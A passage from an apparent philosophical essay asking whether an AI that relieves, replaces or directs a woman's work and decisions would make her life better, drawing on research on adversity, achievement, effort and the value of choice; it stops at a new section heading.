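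Surveys like this are also subject to survivorship bias, because they leave out people whom misfortune has killed or made too ill to fill in questionnaires. This probably makes a large number of misfortunes look less harmful than it is, though it doesn't explain why a few looked better than none. Nietzsche's line has the same weakness, since it is only about people who survived.

Later studies have given mixed results. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Stronger* reports that, in a laboratory test, people with moderate past adversity rated a painful cold-water task as less intense. *Sense of Coherence and Stress-Related Resilience* found no sign that moderate adversity was best, though it mentions another study that did. *Sensitization or inoculation* reports nearly the opposite in one of two American samples, where chronic stress was more closely tied to neuroticism, a tendency towards negative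 emotions, among people with moderate early adversity. *Childhood adversities and home atmosphere as determinants of resilience in old age* found that, among people born in Helsinki, those with more childhood adversities were less resilient in old age.

We should not be very confident, then, that a few misfortunes are better than none. Even if they are, Marion has already had a few. And if they help mainly by making later misfortunes easier to bear, they become less useful as an AI prevents more of the later ones. A child who grew up with such an AI and then lost it would be more worrying.

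### Worry and meaning

*Some key differences between a happy life and a meaningful life* (Baumeister, Vohs and colleagues, 2013) found some support for the idea that an untroubled life would be happy but meaningless. The researchers gave three surveys to almost 400 American adults, according to Scientific American's *A Happy Life May Not Be a Meaningful Life*. People who had more worry, stress and anxiety tended to find their lives more meaningful but less happy. According to The Psychologist, participants used their own definitions of "happy" and "meaningful", and the researchers intended the study to generate ideas for others to test.

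The result doesn't show that worry makes a life meaningful. It could equally be that people worry about whatever gives their lives meaning. Marion worries about her father on the stairs because he matters to her, and a handrail would reduce her worry without making him matter any less. (If the AI took over caring for him, she might lose something else, but that would be a loss of her role, not of her worry.)

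In 2014 the psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener found in surveys from 132 countries that people in poor countries were more likely than people in rich ones to say their lives had meaning, although they were less satisfied with their lives. Poor countries are more religious on average, which explained part of the difference in meaning. This suggests that people can find meaning in very hard conditions, but not that the hardship itself makes their lives meaningful.

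### Grief as part of love

Grief doesn't seem to be a means to anything Marion could get another way. Brady considers grief and remorse appropriate responses to something bad. He accepts that these feelings are bad in themselves, but holds that they can be part of a relation that is good in itself, because they fit what they respond to.

Remorse is the clearest example. Suppose Marion writes to her brother to apologise for something she said six years ago, but having said it doesn't trouble her at all. He may suspect that she isn't really sorry, and he would be right, because part of being sorry is minding what one did. An AI could write her a better letter, but it couldn't make her sorry without causing her some discomfort.

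Love is not so closely tied to grief. Marion loved her mother for about fifty years without grieving for her. Loving her mother may require only that Marion would mind losing her, though how much and for how long is unclear. A widow who can barely eat for a year didn't necessarily love her husband more than one who is cooking for friends within a few months. If an AI softened the worst of Marion's grief but left her sad, it would be hard to argue that it had damaged her love.

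Brady's definition implies that grief is not always suffering, because a person suffers only if she wants the unpleasant experience to stop. Some grieving people want the dead person back but would be horrified to stop missing her. If Marion feels like this, her grief hurts but is not suffering in Brady's sense, and an AI whose job is to end her suffering should leave it alone. If one night she wants the grief to stop, it is then suffering, and the AI would have some reason to help.

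Even if a daughter's grief for her mother is fitting, it may still be bad for the daughter. To show that it is good for her, we would need something like Nozick's view that emotions should fit the facts. An objective list theorist could accept this and count fitting emotions among the things that are good for us. A hedonist would reject it, and might point out that fear of a real danger is also fitting, yet we would rather have neither the fear nor the danger. A defender of grief can agree, because valuing grief doesn't require thinking it good for mothers to die so that their daughters can grieve.

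### Suffering that has happened and suffering that can be prevented

A woman who had polio as a child may say in old age that the illness made her patient and led her to become a nurse, and that she wouldn't undo it. She will still want her granddaughter vaccinated. These views are consistent because she already has the life that followed her illness, and she loves its particular friends and work. Her granddaughter has no such life to be attached to. Polio might kill her or leave her with nothing but pain, and she can learn patience in other ways.

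The grandmother's judgement is also weak evidence that polio was good for her. She can't know who she would have become without it, and she has had sixty years to make the best of what happened. Brady argues that taking a positive attitude to their own suffering tends to make people happier. If so, she has a good reason to look for value in her illness even if she would have been better off without it.

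Neither Brady nor Seery and colleagues recommend leaving people to suffer, and the latter say explicitly that their results do not support deliberately exposing people to trauma. Even if suffering benefits people on average, that would not be enough to justify withholding relief from a particular person. We would need reason to think that ending her suffering would deprive her of something worth more than the relief.

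Marion's migraines fall far short of that standard. Her grief might meet it if she wants to keep it. Her remorse has the best chance, because she can't be sorry without it, and her brother may not accept her letter if she isn't sorry. The AI should probably let the remorse keep her awake on the night she writes to him, though that would be hard to justify if she were still lying awake a year after he had forgiven her.

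## What is lost when a result comes without effort?

A migraine stops Marion from working, but effort is a large part of repairing a cello. In the replacement version of her life, a machine does the repair, and the cello has nothing wrong with it. If Marion has lost something, it must be because she didn't repair the cello herself.

### What makes something an achievement

A person who gets a result without effort may have lost an achievement. Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, summarises her theory that an achievement is a difficult process, carried out competently, that ends in a product. The process must be carried out competently because luck doesn't count. Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, give the example of a lottery winner, who bought the ticket but hardly achieved her wealth. The process must also be difficult, so buttoning a coat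 isn't an achievement for most adults, even though they do it competently.

On this theory, difficulty is part of what makes something an achievement. A machine can make it easier to get a mended cello, but the easier the mending becomes, the smaller the achievement of doing it.

In *The Value of Achievements* (2012), Bradford argues that achievements are valuable partly because they are difficult, which she finds strange, since we usually try to avoid difficulty. The natural explanation of their value is what they produce, such as a cure for cancer, but she argues that this can't account for all of it. A marathon runner, for example, produces very little. On her perfectionist explanation, the will is a characteristic human capacity, exercising it is good in itself, and people exercise it by doing difficult things.

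Thomas Hurka also defends the value of difficulty, in *Games and the Good* (2006), but he puts more weight on planning. To close the crack, Marion has to take the front off the cello, clean the old glue from the edges, line them up, glue them and fit small patches of wood behind the join. Each step has to prepare for the next, and she has to be right about how they fit together. Hurka compares carrying out a plan, which makes the world match our minds, with knowledge, which is a match in the other direction. He thinks carrying out a long plan with many connected parts is worth more than carrying out a short one, just as understanding a whole theory is worth more than knowing one isolated fact.

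The two explanations differ on a task that is hard but simple, such as holding a heavy bucket at arm's length for ten minutes, which takes a great deal of will and almost no planning. Marion's repair takes plenty of both, so on either explanation she loses something when the machine does it.

### Games and unnecessary obstacles

Hurka's paper builds on the philosopher Bernard Suits's definition of playing a game, in *The Grasshopper* (1978), as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants a ball to end up in a hole, a goal we can describe without mentioning golf. The rules forbid the most efficient method, which is to walk over and drop the ball in. The golfer accepts the rules because without them there would be no game.

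A machine could carry the ball to all eighteen holes very efficiently, but it would be useless to a golfer. She still cares about efficiency within the rules, since she wants to take as few strokes as possible. An AI could therefore help her by correcting her swing, but swinging for her would defeat the purpose.

Hurka uses games to isolate the value of difficulty. Nobody cares whether a ball is in a hole, so if playing golf well is worth anything, the worth has to come from the playing. And if difficulty can make a game worth playing, it should also add value to other hard activities, beyond the value of their results. A sceptic could reply that golf is good for people because they enjoy it and get fresh air. To test that, we could imagine two golfers who enjoy the afternoon equally, but one plays superbly while a machine secretly steers every ball the other hits. Many people will think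 the first golfer had the better afternoon, but a hedonist will not.

Marion's repair is not a game, because she didn't accept its obstacles for the sake of having them. She would readily switch to a faster-setting glue. But she wants to do the mending as well as have a mended cello, and the machine mends the cello so well that it leaves her nothing to do.

### Is difficulty good, or just expensive?

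Several people who value effort reject the idea that difficulty is good in itself, which would apparently imply that Marion could improve her life by using a blunt gouge. Danaher and Nyholm, following work by Hannah Maslen, Julian Savulescu and Carin Hunt, hold that nobody earns extra praise by making a task arbitrarily harder, and that finding an easier way can also be an achievement. The philosopher Zoë Johnson King, interviewed in the Harvard Gazette's *What is creativity without sweat and tears?*, says she loves trying hard, and that what people put into a goal can make the result reflect better on them. But she denies that effort is an end in itself, and says someone who tries "hard but not smart" is wasting resources.

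Bradford could reply that the blunt gouge has drawbacks that her theory can account for, since it might damage the cello and would keep the next customer waiting. Without these drawbacks, using it looks less silly. Some woodworkers refuse to use power tools even though they have nothing to prove and nobody is paying them for the extra hours. They have turned their woodwork into a game in Suits's sense, and they aren't obviously making a mistake.

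Effortless excellence is a bigger problem for theories that base achievement on difficulty. Danaher and Nyholm point out that an opera Mozart composed with less effort than a lesser composer would have needed may be no less of an achievement. Hirji (2019), in *Not Always Worth the Effort*, argues that these theories go wrong here because they account only for the will. She proposes that an achievement fully exercises one or more of a range of human capacities. On her view, Marion's finest work might be a repair she makes almost automatically. But if a machine does the repair, Marion exercises none of her capacities, so Hirji's correction gives no reason to think better of replacement.

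A related problem is that if we measure an achievement by effort, Marion's repairs become smaller achievements as she gets better at them. Danaher and Nyholm reply that an amateur marathon runner may struggle more on the day than a professional, but the professional has given up years to training, and we should count that too. *The Competition Account of Achievement-Value* (2019) instead measures difficulty by how hard other people would have to work to compete, so a virtuoso's easy performance can be a great achievement, and so can a lucky success.

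This second answer makes achievement depend on who the competitors are. If they include a machine that can match Marion's repair in an afternoon, her repair is less of an achievement even when she does all of it herself. If they include only people, the machine makes no difference. The South Korean Go player Lee Sedol seems to have counted machines among his competitors. He had won eighteen world titles when AlphaGo, a program made by DeepMind, beat him 4–1 in 2016. He retired in 2019, explaining that he would not be at the top even if he became number one. On Bradford's theory, his wins against people were no less of an achievement, because they were as hard for him as ever. But he cared about being the best. Marion has never thought of herself as the best repairer in the world, so she is less likely to mind that something else is better.

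Effort can be a burden and still be part of what we want from an activity. Parents often find a small child exhausting, but few would agree to have the child raised elsewhere until eighteen, even if the child came back polite and well educated. An economist might say this overcomplicates things, because effort is a burden that we pay people to put up with, and we should take the easier of two routes to the same result. That is right about Marion's invoices but only half right about the cello, where the effort is also part of the aim.

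A hedonist can accept that example and explain it by the pleasure of raising children. Jeff Behrends, who works on the ethics of technology at Harvard, told the Harvard Gazette that under nearly all the main theories, a typical good human life involves hard work towards some end, but that the theories differ on why. People seldom had to settle which explanation was right while results required labour, but they may have to once a machine can deliver the results without it.

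### What people pay for their own work

Psychologists have found that people avoid effort and also value what it produces, which they call the effort paradox. Inzlicht, Campbell and Saunders (2025), in *Effort paradox redux*, describe effort as both a deterrent and a motivator, and suggest that this keeps people from doing too little or too much. Scollon and King (2004), in *Is the good life the easy life?*, mention an earlier finding that people are three times as likely to be happily absorbed in a challenge at work as in their leisure time, but that most of them say at work that they would rather be doing something else.

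Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2011), in *The IKEA effect*, tested whether people would pay more for something they had built themselves. Some of the 52 participants assembled a plain black storage box, while the others inspected the same box ready-made. Everyone could then bid for the box under rules that made it sensible to bid what it was worth to them. The builders bid 78 cents on average, compared with 48 cents for the others.

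In a second experiment, people folded a paper frog or crane and bid 23 cents for it. Others bid only 5 cents for the same frogs and cranes, but 27 cents for ones that experts had folded. The folders didn't seem to know that others valued their work less. In an extra group of fourteen, people guessed that other students would bid about as much as they had.

Effort alone did not produce the effect. Norton and colleagues had 118 students bid on small Lego sets, their own and a partner's. Students who had built their set offered 84 cents for it and 42 cents for their partner's. Students who had to take their set apart after building it offered 43 cents for it and 29 cents for their partner's, a difference that could be due to chance. In the last experiment, people who finished a storage box bid $1.46 for it, while people whom the researchers stopped two steps from the end bid 59 cents. That comparison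 is a little unfair, since a finished box is slightly more useful. So Marion's spoiled first attempt might have meant little to her if she had never finished the second.

These bids measure what people value, not what is good for them. Someone who pays 23 cents for a frog that everyone else prices at 5 may be overrating her own work, or she may know it is a poor frog and want it because she made it. Norton and colleagues think that completing a task makes people feel competent, and Mochon, Norton and Ariely pursued this explanation in *Bolstering and Restoring Feelings of Competence via the IKEA Effect*. If only the feeling matters, an AI could look for other ways to make Marion feel competent. A perfectionist would object that she also needs to be competent, and experiments with storage boxes cannot settle which view is right.

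### Effort and the feeling of meaning

In other experiments, researchers asked people directly how meaningful a task was. Zohar and colleagues summarise the results of one such paper, *Experimental evidence that exerting effort increases meaning* (Campbell, Wang and Inzlicht, 2025). People found pointless tasks more purposeful when the researchers made them harder. They also found prose they had written themselves more meaningful than prose they had written with ChatGPT's help, and they wanted as much money for their own mediocre writing as for the more polished AI-assisted version.

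Tasks felt more meaningful as they took more effort, up to a point, and then less so. An AI that helped Marion past an impasse in repairing the cracked cello might therefore leave the repair feeling more meaningful to her than it would have without help. But the finding doesn't establish how much effort would be best for her, and the amount would probably be different for an apprentice.

These results are about the feeling of meaning. If a pointless task feels purposeful just because it is hard, as one of them suggests, then feeling that an activity is meaningful is poor evidence that it really is. Effort might be misleading Marion about the value of her work in the same way. Unlike the pointless tasks, her work has a point that she can name, but we can't tell from the experiments how much of her feeling comes from that point and how much from the difficulty.

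The feeling also isn't tied to paid work. In *Effortful leisure is a source of meaning in everyday life*, Campbell, Depow and colleagues (2025) ran five studies with 2,569 people to test whether demanding hobbies could make up for shorter working hours, and found that such hobbies are a source of meaning. If replacement freed Marion's days, she could spend them on something hard.

Whether she would want to may depend on her past. In *The pleasure of effort*, Kraus, Mlynski and colleagues (2025) rewarded some of their 194 participants according to how much effort they put into a mental task, then gave everyone an unrewarded task. Those who had been rewarded for effort showed more activity in the muscle that lifts the corners of the mouth after exerting themselves. This suggests that people can learn to enjoy effort. Marion learned this long ago, but a child who never had to try hard for anything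 might not learn it, and might then be quite content with replacement.

### Do people think the good life is easy?

Scollon and King asked whether effort is part of the good life, found mixed results, and concluded that "it depends". Zohar and colleagues cite them for a stronger claim, that people "consistently" rate effortful lives as more desirable and morally better even though they claim to prefer ease.

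Participants read a survey about a job, apparently filled in by the person who had it, and rated how desirable and how morally good that person's life was. In the first study, with 381 American adults, effort meant long hours. Participants thought a person on a middling income was better off working part-time than sixty hours a week, but that the hours made no difference for very rich or very poor people. They also didn't think working long hours made anyone a better person.

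In the second study, effort meant hard, absorbing work that left the person exhausted at the end of the day. A group of nearly 190 students preferred a meaningful life with effort to one without it. A group of 178 older adults, recruited partly at health fairs, preferred the easy one. Scollon and King suggest this was because the older adults had families and other commitments that needed their energy. Both groups thought the hard workers were morally better.

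For their third study, Scollon and King stopped describing effort as exhausting and surveyed people waiting for jury service in Dallas. (The abstract reports 359 participants, but only 275 completed everything, and the statistics fit the smaller number.) These people did prefer effort, especially for someone who was already happy. A happy life scored 11.8 for desirability with hard work and 8.9 without it, while effort made little difference to the scores for unhappy lives. The researchers acknowledge some irony in this, since people seem willing to work hard, "but only if it is easy".

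These findings bear more directly on wellbeing than the others because the participants judged how desirable a whole life was. But they were judging strangers from a one-page form, and some of their admiration for hard work was moral. The second study also suggests who might welcome an AI's help. Marion looks after her father and wakes in pain, so she is more like the people at the health fair than the students.

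### The washing machine and the hearth

*Against frictionless AI*, by Zohar and colleagues, uses "friction" to mean the difficulty people meet on the way to a goal, often with some frustration and with feedback that shows them where they went wrong. The paper compares a hiker who climbs to a summit with people who take a chairlift. All of them get the view, but only the hiker gets what comes from the climb. Zohar and colleagues also fear a cycle in which people compare their own efforts with a machine's output, find them inadequate, try less, and come to depend on the machine even more.

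They see that the argument might also count against washing machines, power steering and spellcheckers, which remove friction too. They answer that such devices remove *excess* friction, meaning tedious or insurmountable obstacles from which people gain little, and that the benefits usually outweigh any loss of meaning. They think AI is different because it takes over intellectual and creative work, and because it removes so much friction that the beneficial kind goes too. For example, a person can get from an idea to a finished draft without questioning anything on the way.

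The first difference, between intellectual and manual work, doesn't help us much with Marion. Her letters to the insurer are intellectual work, and she would be glad never to write another. Mending a cello is largely manual. The letters are a chore and the mending is worth doing because of how she cares about each task and what each demands of her. A device for either kind of work could therefore take away work that is worth doing.

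Some older technologies also took away more than tedium. In *Technology and the Character of Contemporary Life* (1984), the philosopher Albert Borgmann contrasted central heating with the hearth or wood stove it replaced. Someone had to cut the wood and keep the fire going, and the family sat together around it in the evening to keep warm. Central heating supplies the same warmth more evenly, at the turn of a dial, from a boiler that is out of sight. Borgmann called this kind of technology a *device*, meaning something that delivers one commodity and frees people from everything that used to come with it, including the work, the skill and the company.

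The hearth also came with smoke, ash and freezing bedrooms, and most families did not choose it as a way of spending time together. Many people who remember it would still choose radiators and find another reason to sit in one room. But Borgmann's example shows how a device can do exactly what people wanted and still remove something they never thought to ask for, which makes the loss hard to prevent.

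Marion's Thursdays are a good example. In the replacement version, her father has good food and conversation. Marion's cooking is ordinary and hardly an achievement, but it is something she does for her father, and it brings her to his kitchen once a week. Without the cooking, perhaps she would still visit every week and they would enjoy the extra hour. Or she might visit only once a fortnight, because he wouldn't go hungry if she missed a week.

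Central heating left families plenty of other work to do together, and a washing machine takes over only the laundry. The second difference that Zohar and colleagues describe matters here, because people who lost a task to an earlier machine could usually turn to another that still required a person, while an AI that can do nearly everything may do that one too. This difference is large, although it is one of degree.

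Zohar and colleagues don't want everyone to avoid AI. They think it matters how old people are and how much they have already learned. Someone who has learned to persevere and recover from failure can use AI to save time, but a younger person may skip the struggles that teach these things. Schools still ask students to show their working even though calculators exist. The psychiatrist Robert Waldinger told the Harvard Gazette that as a child he had to write an essay every week and agonised over it. At twelve he would have been delighted to stop, but he is now glad his teachers made him do it.

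If effort is valuable only for what it teaches, then by this standard Marion, at fifty-three, can safely use the machines. But Zohar and colleagues also argue that effort gives achievements their meaning, a reason that still applies after someone has finished learning. An experienced repairer would learn less from the next cello than her apprentice would, but repairing it would be just as much of an achievement.

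### Whose achievement is it?

Danaher and Nyholm use the term "achievement gap" for the loss of people's chances to achieve things at work because of automation. They list four things that affect how great an achievement is: the value of what the person produced, how far she caused it other than by luck, how much effort, time or stress it took, and whether she acted voluntarily. None of these is decisive alone. Automation threatens the first three because it tends to leave people with less valuable tasks, cut the causal link between what they do and the result, and make their tasks less demanding.

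Marion could share a repair with a machine by planning the work and letting the machine cut, by maintaining the machine while it did both, or by cutting where the machine told her to. Danaher and Nyholm think she would lose the least by planning. They compare people who maintain machines to a band's road crew, whose work is necessary but who don't give the performance. They rank following a machine's orders well below supervising it, because the person no longer uses her independence or creativity, like a warehouse worker who walks the route an algorithm has chosen.

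That ranking fits the warehouse better than the workshop. The musician in their comparison may well be playing somebody else's song, and playing it well is still an achievement. Whose achievement it is depends on which part of the task is difficult and who does that part. If the AI worked out where to cut but only a very steady hand could make the cut, much of the achievement would be Marion's.

In the replacement version, though, Marion overcomes none of it. She only agreed to let the machine do the job, and agreeing was not difficult. Danaher and Nyholm doubt that even AlphaGo's designers can be credited with its wins. The program worked out strategies that surprised them, so they were not responsible for its particular winning moves. Their achievement was building the program, not winning at Go. The same doubt applies to the engineers behind Marion's machine, who may never have held a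 cello. The machine itself is no better a candidate on Bradford's theory, since a routine afternoon's work is hardly difficult for it, if a machine can find anything difficult at all.

So perhaps nobody achieved the repair. Many good results are nobody's achievement, as when rain ends a drought. The cellist doesn't need anyone to have achieved his repair, but Marion used to get something from achieving such repairs, and nobody gets it now.

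Real cases are often less clear. The philosopher Mathias Risse told the Harvard Gazette that he now regards the chatbot Claude as having co-author status in his field. He added that a person still has to judge what it writes, and that he can because he learned his trade without it. A book he wrote with Claude could still be his achievement, though a smaller one than if he had written it alone, unless the help let him attempt a harder book.

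Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, makes a similar point about work in general. Danaher and Nyholm show that automation may remove some achievements, but it doesn't follow that people will have fewer overall, because automation may also make new ones possible. To establish a net loss, they would have to show that automation removes more tasks that allow achievement than it creates, which is a prediction about the economy. Scripter thinks they are right to worry about people who take orders from machines, but he would describe those people as losing autonomy.

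His argument applies best to the relief version. Without migraines and invoices, Marion has more days at the bench, so she will probably achieve more. The argument helps less in the replacement version, where the AI does whatever work she cares about. She could give up repairing and learn to design new instruments, but if she came to care about that, the AI would take it over too. She could end the year having achieved nothing herself, even if the AI did every task efficiently.

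Marion can still pick up a gouge, but Scripter mentions Sebastian Knell and Markus Rüther's worry that full automation would also make trying pointless, since nobody can sensibly set out to produce a result that a machine will produce anyway. If she mends a cello by hand while the machine stands idle, she has chosen a slow method over a fast one because the slow one is hard, and by Suits's definition her trade has become a game.

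Bradford and Hurka would both say that the game is worth playing, because closing the crack in the cello is as hard as it ever was and takes the same will and planning. But the musician would now get his cello back without her, so her work loses the part of its value that came from returning it to him. Danaher and Nyholm would count this as a loss.

The game is also easier to give up than her trade was. When she spoiled her first attempt, she had to start again because a cellist was waiting. Now she can switch on the machine, and it will close the crack by evening. If finishing matters as much as Norton and colleagues found, she may need to be stubborn to get much out of her freedom to try.

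## Is choosing for oneself part of a good life or only a means to one?

Marion can leave the machine off and mend the cello by hand because she still decides how to spend her days. In the direction version, the AI makes that decision too, and makes it well. If choosing matters only because it usually gets people what is good for them, she has lost nothing and has probably gained. But if choosing for herself is part of what makes her life good for her, she is missing something even if the AI is always right.

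### Mill's reasons for planning one's own life

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill called individuality one of the elements of wellbeing. He was attacking custom, by which he meant doing things because other people do them, and he gave several reasons for a person to plan her own life instead. Some of those reasons don't apply to Marion, because her alternative to using her own judgement is to follow an adviser that knows better than she does.

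One of Mill's reasons is that a plan made for people in general may not fit Marion. Customs record what other people have learned, but those people may have had too little experience or misread it, or their lesson may be wrong for someone with an unusual character. Mill pointed out that a man can't get a coat or a pair of boots to fit unless they are made to his measure or he has a warehouse to choose from, and he asked whether it was easier to fit him with a life than with a coat. This is a good argument against making everyone live alike, but it would give Marion no reason to refuse advice from an AI that could predict how she would get on at the museum. The argument still applies to real advisers, human or artificial, whose predictions about her may be less accurate than they seem.

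Mill also cared about what choosing does for the person who chooses. He held that people use their judgement, perception and even moral preference "only in making a choice", and that these powers grow stronger with use, as muscles do. He considered someone guided along a good path and kept out of harm's way, much like Marion under direction, and asked what would be "his comparative worth as a human being". A more reliable adviser makes this problem worse because it gives her less reason to think.

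Perfectionists will agree with Mill that using these powers is good in itself. But he was writing about a person's worth, not about how well her life goes for her. He also exaggerated when he said that we use these powers only when we make choices. Marion would use her judgement if she played chess or advised a friend about his divorce, and the AI could arrange plenty of such activities while still running her life. If using these powers were all that mattered, those activities should be enough.

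Mill imagined automatons in human form that built houses, tried legal cases and said prayers, and he thought it would be a considerable loss to exchange people for them. He was worried about people who become like machines because they never act on desires of their own. He was not objecting to having machines build houses.

Mill's boldest claim was that if a person has reasonable common sense and experience, "his own mode of laying out his existence is the best", simply because it is his own. No adviser could weaken this reason, because even a better plan from the AI would not be one that Marion made. However, Mill went straight on to say that even sheep differ from one another and that coats and boots have to fit the wearer, so he may have meant only that people's own plans tend to suit them. "The best" is also too strong, since plenty of sensible people have made bad plans. More plausibly,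 a plan is better in one way for being Marion's own, but a much better plan from someone else could outweigh this.

### What people want from a choice

Mill said little about why it should matter to Marion who made the plan. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon (1986) gave a fuller answer in *The Significance of Choice*, where he distinguished several reasons for wanting what happens to us to depend on our choices.

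A choice has *instrumental* value if it is a good way of getting something else. Marion orders her own dinner because she knows what she likes. This value depends on who knows more, so she might leave the wine to a friend who understands wine, and she could leave everything to a perfect AI.

Scanlon later used the term *representative* value for the value a choice has when we want the result to reflect our own taste or feelings. He wanted to choose the pictures for his walls, although an art expert might choose better ones. An AI might find a birthday present that Marion's father liked more than anything she would have bought, but the present wouldn't show what she thought he would like.

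A choice has *symbolic* value if being denied it would mark someone as incompetent or inferior. In a society where adults choose whom to marry, a woman may resent having her parents choose for her even if she likes the man. *The concise argument*, an editorial in the Journal of Medical Ethics, describes how Tom Walker applied this idea to medicine. A patient may not care which of two very similar antibiotics he takes but still mind if his doctor doesn't ask.

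When the AI knows better, choosing for oneself loses only its instrumental value. Its representative value remains, and this makes choosing part of some goods rather than just a means to them, because nobody else can choose a present that expresses Marion's own idea of her father. But few choices are like this. For example, the date of her boiler service expresses nothing about her.

Symbolic value depends on what other people do. If a court appointed an AI to run Marion's life after an illness, while her neighbours ran their own, she might feel humiliated. If all her neighbours had one too, she would have less reason to feel that way, though she might still want to choose her father's present.

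### Raz on being the author of one's life

The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that in societies like ours, living well requires autonomy, which he understood as being partly the author of one's own life. For this, he thought, a person needs the mental abilities to form plans and carry them out, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation.

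Raz illustrated the need for options with two examples. A man is trapped for life in a pit with enough food, and he can choose only things like when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his left ear. A woman shares a small island with a fierce animal that hunts her constantly, so she can think only about staying alive. Both make choices all day, but his are all trivial and the animal forces all of hers.

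These examples suggest that an AI could make Marion more autonomous or less. Her migraines and the insurer's letters make it harder for her to think about anything else, as the animal does for the woman on the island. An AI that relieved her of them would free her to think about other things. An AI that directed her life could leave her, like the man in the pit, with only trivial choices such as whether to have tea or coffee.

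Raz allowed that people could live well in societies where custom settled their work and marriages, but he thought autonomy was necessary in a society where people have to find their own jobs, homes and partners. Marion has lived in such a society for fifty-three years, and she largely chose her own trade and friends. Someone born into a world where AIs arranged everything might not need autonomy in the same way. If so, choosing could be part of a good life for Marion without being part of every good human life.

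Novelists have defended choice more fiercely. The narrator of Fyodor Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground* (1864) imagines that what is best for everyone could be calculated and set out in a table. He insists that people would go against it on purpose, to prove that they were people and not piano keys. In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), a character known as the Savage rejects a comfortable society and claims the right to be unhappy. Neither book proves that choosing for oneself is part of a good life. Dostoevsky's narrator is spiteful and miserable, and Huxley's rulers breed and condition their citizens, so readers may be recoiling from the breeding and conditioning rather than from the loss of choice.

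### Why someone might be better off not choosing

The philosopher Sarah Conly thinks people overrate choice. In *Against Autonomy* (2013), she argues that we often know what we want in the long run but predictably fail to get it, because we misjudge risks and give too much weight to the present. A smoker may want a long, healthy life far more than he wants cigarettes, and still smoke. Conly therefore defends *coercive paternalism*, in which a government forbids some choices for people's own good, and she would ban cigarettes. She would allow such a law only if the choice it forbids works against people's own long-term aims, the law is effective, its benefits exceed its costs, and it is the most efficient way to prevent the harm.

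Conly wants to correct people's means, not their ends. Her argument might justify an AI overruling Marion if she wanted her back to get better but kept putting off treatment. It gives much less support for overruling her about the museum job, because she hasn't yet decided whether she cares more about security or about her own workshop, and nobody can correct her means until she has. Conly is also defending a limited set of laws, not a manager for each person's whole life. But she is right that letting people choose can leave them worse off. Even if choosing the next cigarette is good in itself for a smoker, it is surely worth less to him than ten more years of life.

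Choosing can be a burden even when people do it well. In an experiment published in 2000, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table in a Californian grocery shop. About 30 per cent of shoppers who stopped at a display of six jams bought a jar, compared with 3 per cent of those who stopped at a display of twenty-four. This became a famous example of having too many options, but Benjamin Scheibehenne and his colleagues combined the results of fifty experiments in 2010 and found an average effect close to zero. Large selections seem to put people off in some settings but not in others.

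Being responsible for a choice can be harder to bear than having many options. Simona Botti and her colleagues (2009) interviewed American and French parents whose babies had died after doctors withdrew life support. The American parents, who had made the decision themselves, felt more pain about it afterwards than the French parents, whose doctors had made it. Marion may one day have to decide whether her father should go into a nursing home. She might reasonably want someone else to decide, and her life might go better if they did.

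A defender of choice can accept this, because choosing to delegate is itself a choice. If Marion asks a friend to order for her, she relies on her own judgement of the friend. But this reply is less convincing if she delegates everything, because she would use her judgement once and then not again for thirty years. Having chosen who decides for her would not make the later decisions her own.

People also agree to things without thinking them through. In *Responsibility and the Value of Choice*, Scanlon describes someone rushing to meet a deadline who clicks "Agree" on software terms because there is no time to read them. Marion could hand over her life to an AI in much the same way.

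### What people pay to keep a decision

Economists have tried to measure how much people want to decide for themselves. This is difficult because someone may keep a decision only because she expects to make it better than anyone else would. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) addressed this with a two-stage experiment. Participants who had the right to make a decision about a project first stated the minimum effort another person would have to put in before they would delegate it. At that level of effort, keeping the decision and delegating it should have been equally attractive to them. Each option amounted to a lottery with known prizes and chances, so the researchers later asked the participants to price the two lotteries with no decision attached.

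If participants had cared only about money, they should have put the same price on both lotteries. On average, they valued the one that went with delegating about 17 per cent more, so they had wanted that much extra before they would let someone else decide.

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, asked people to bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly, for a prize of $20. Participants had already estimated their own and their partner's chances of answering correctly, so the researchers could separate overconfidence from a preference for control. Based on those estimates, participants who cared only about money would have bet on themselves 56.4 per cent of the time. They did so 64.9 per cent of the time, and the average participant was willing to give up between 8 and 15 per cent of her expected earnings to stay in control.

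In the earlier working version of *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) put this at between $0.62 and $1.19. But the most common amount was zero. Just over a quarter of participants would pay to keep control, and some preferred to avoid it. Participants were betting on their own answers rather than making plans, so their choices may reflect wanting to do things for oneself, which Marion loses through replacement, as much as wanting to decide.

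Dykstra, Exley and Niederle (2022), in *When Do Individuals Give Up Agency?*, found that people's willingness to give up the same decision can depend on the timing. They gave American online workers several problems about how to invest $2. For each problem, participants could pay 25 cents to implement their own choice, or pay nothing and accept, without seeing it, the choice of "Pat", another worker who usually chose what most people chose. The table shows how often people left the choice to Pat.

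| What the participant had done before | What she had to do to keep control | How often she left it to Pat |
|---|---|---|
| Had not seen the problem | Choose an option | 55% |
| Had already chosen once | Choose again | 46% |
| Had already chosen once | Stick with her earlier choice | 31% |

People's wish to avoid making a decision accounted for almost two-thirds of the difference between 55 and 31 per cent. In another version, people who hadn't seen the problem left 36 per cent of their choices to a computer that picked at random. The stakes were very small, though, since only one randomly selected decision counted towards each person's pay. People who are willing to let a computer pick a gamble for them might still object strongly to it picking their job.

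These economists say a decision right has intrinsic value when people will give up more money for it than it earns them. Like the bids for home-made storage boxes, these sums measure what people want, not what is good for them. If paying 25 cents to choose showed that choosing was good for people, then leaving the choice to Pat should show that choosing was bad for them.

A desire theorist can still say that control is good for those who want it, and only for them. Owens and colleagues are also cautious about concluding that people who give up money for control are worse off. Someone who loses money through overconfidence clearly is worse off, but someone who gives up the same amount because she wants control may not be.

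It is also uncertain how much control people want. *Don't patronize me!*, an article on preferences for authorship, discusses a 2016 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which people were unwilling to use algorithms that predicted far better than they did unless they could change the results slightly. The article suggests that people may want some authorship of a result even when their contribution makes little difference. If Marion only wanted to feel involved, an AI could satisfy her by giving her a few harmless decisions each day. But if she wanted to run her own life, those decisions would only hide the fact that she wasn't doing so.

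### Decisions that people bring to an AI assistant

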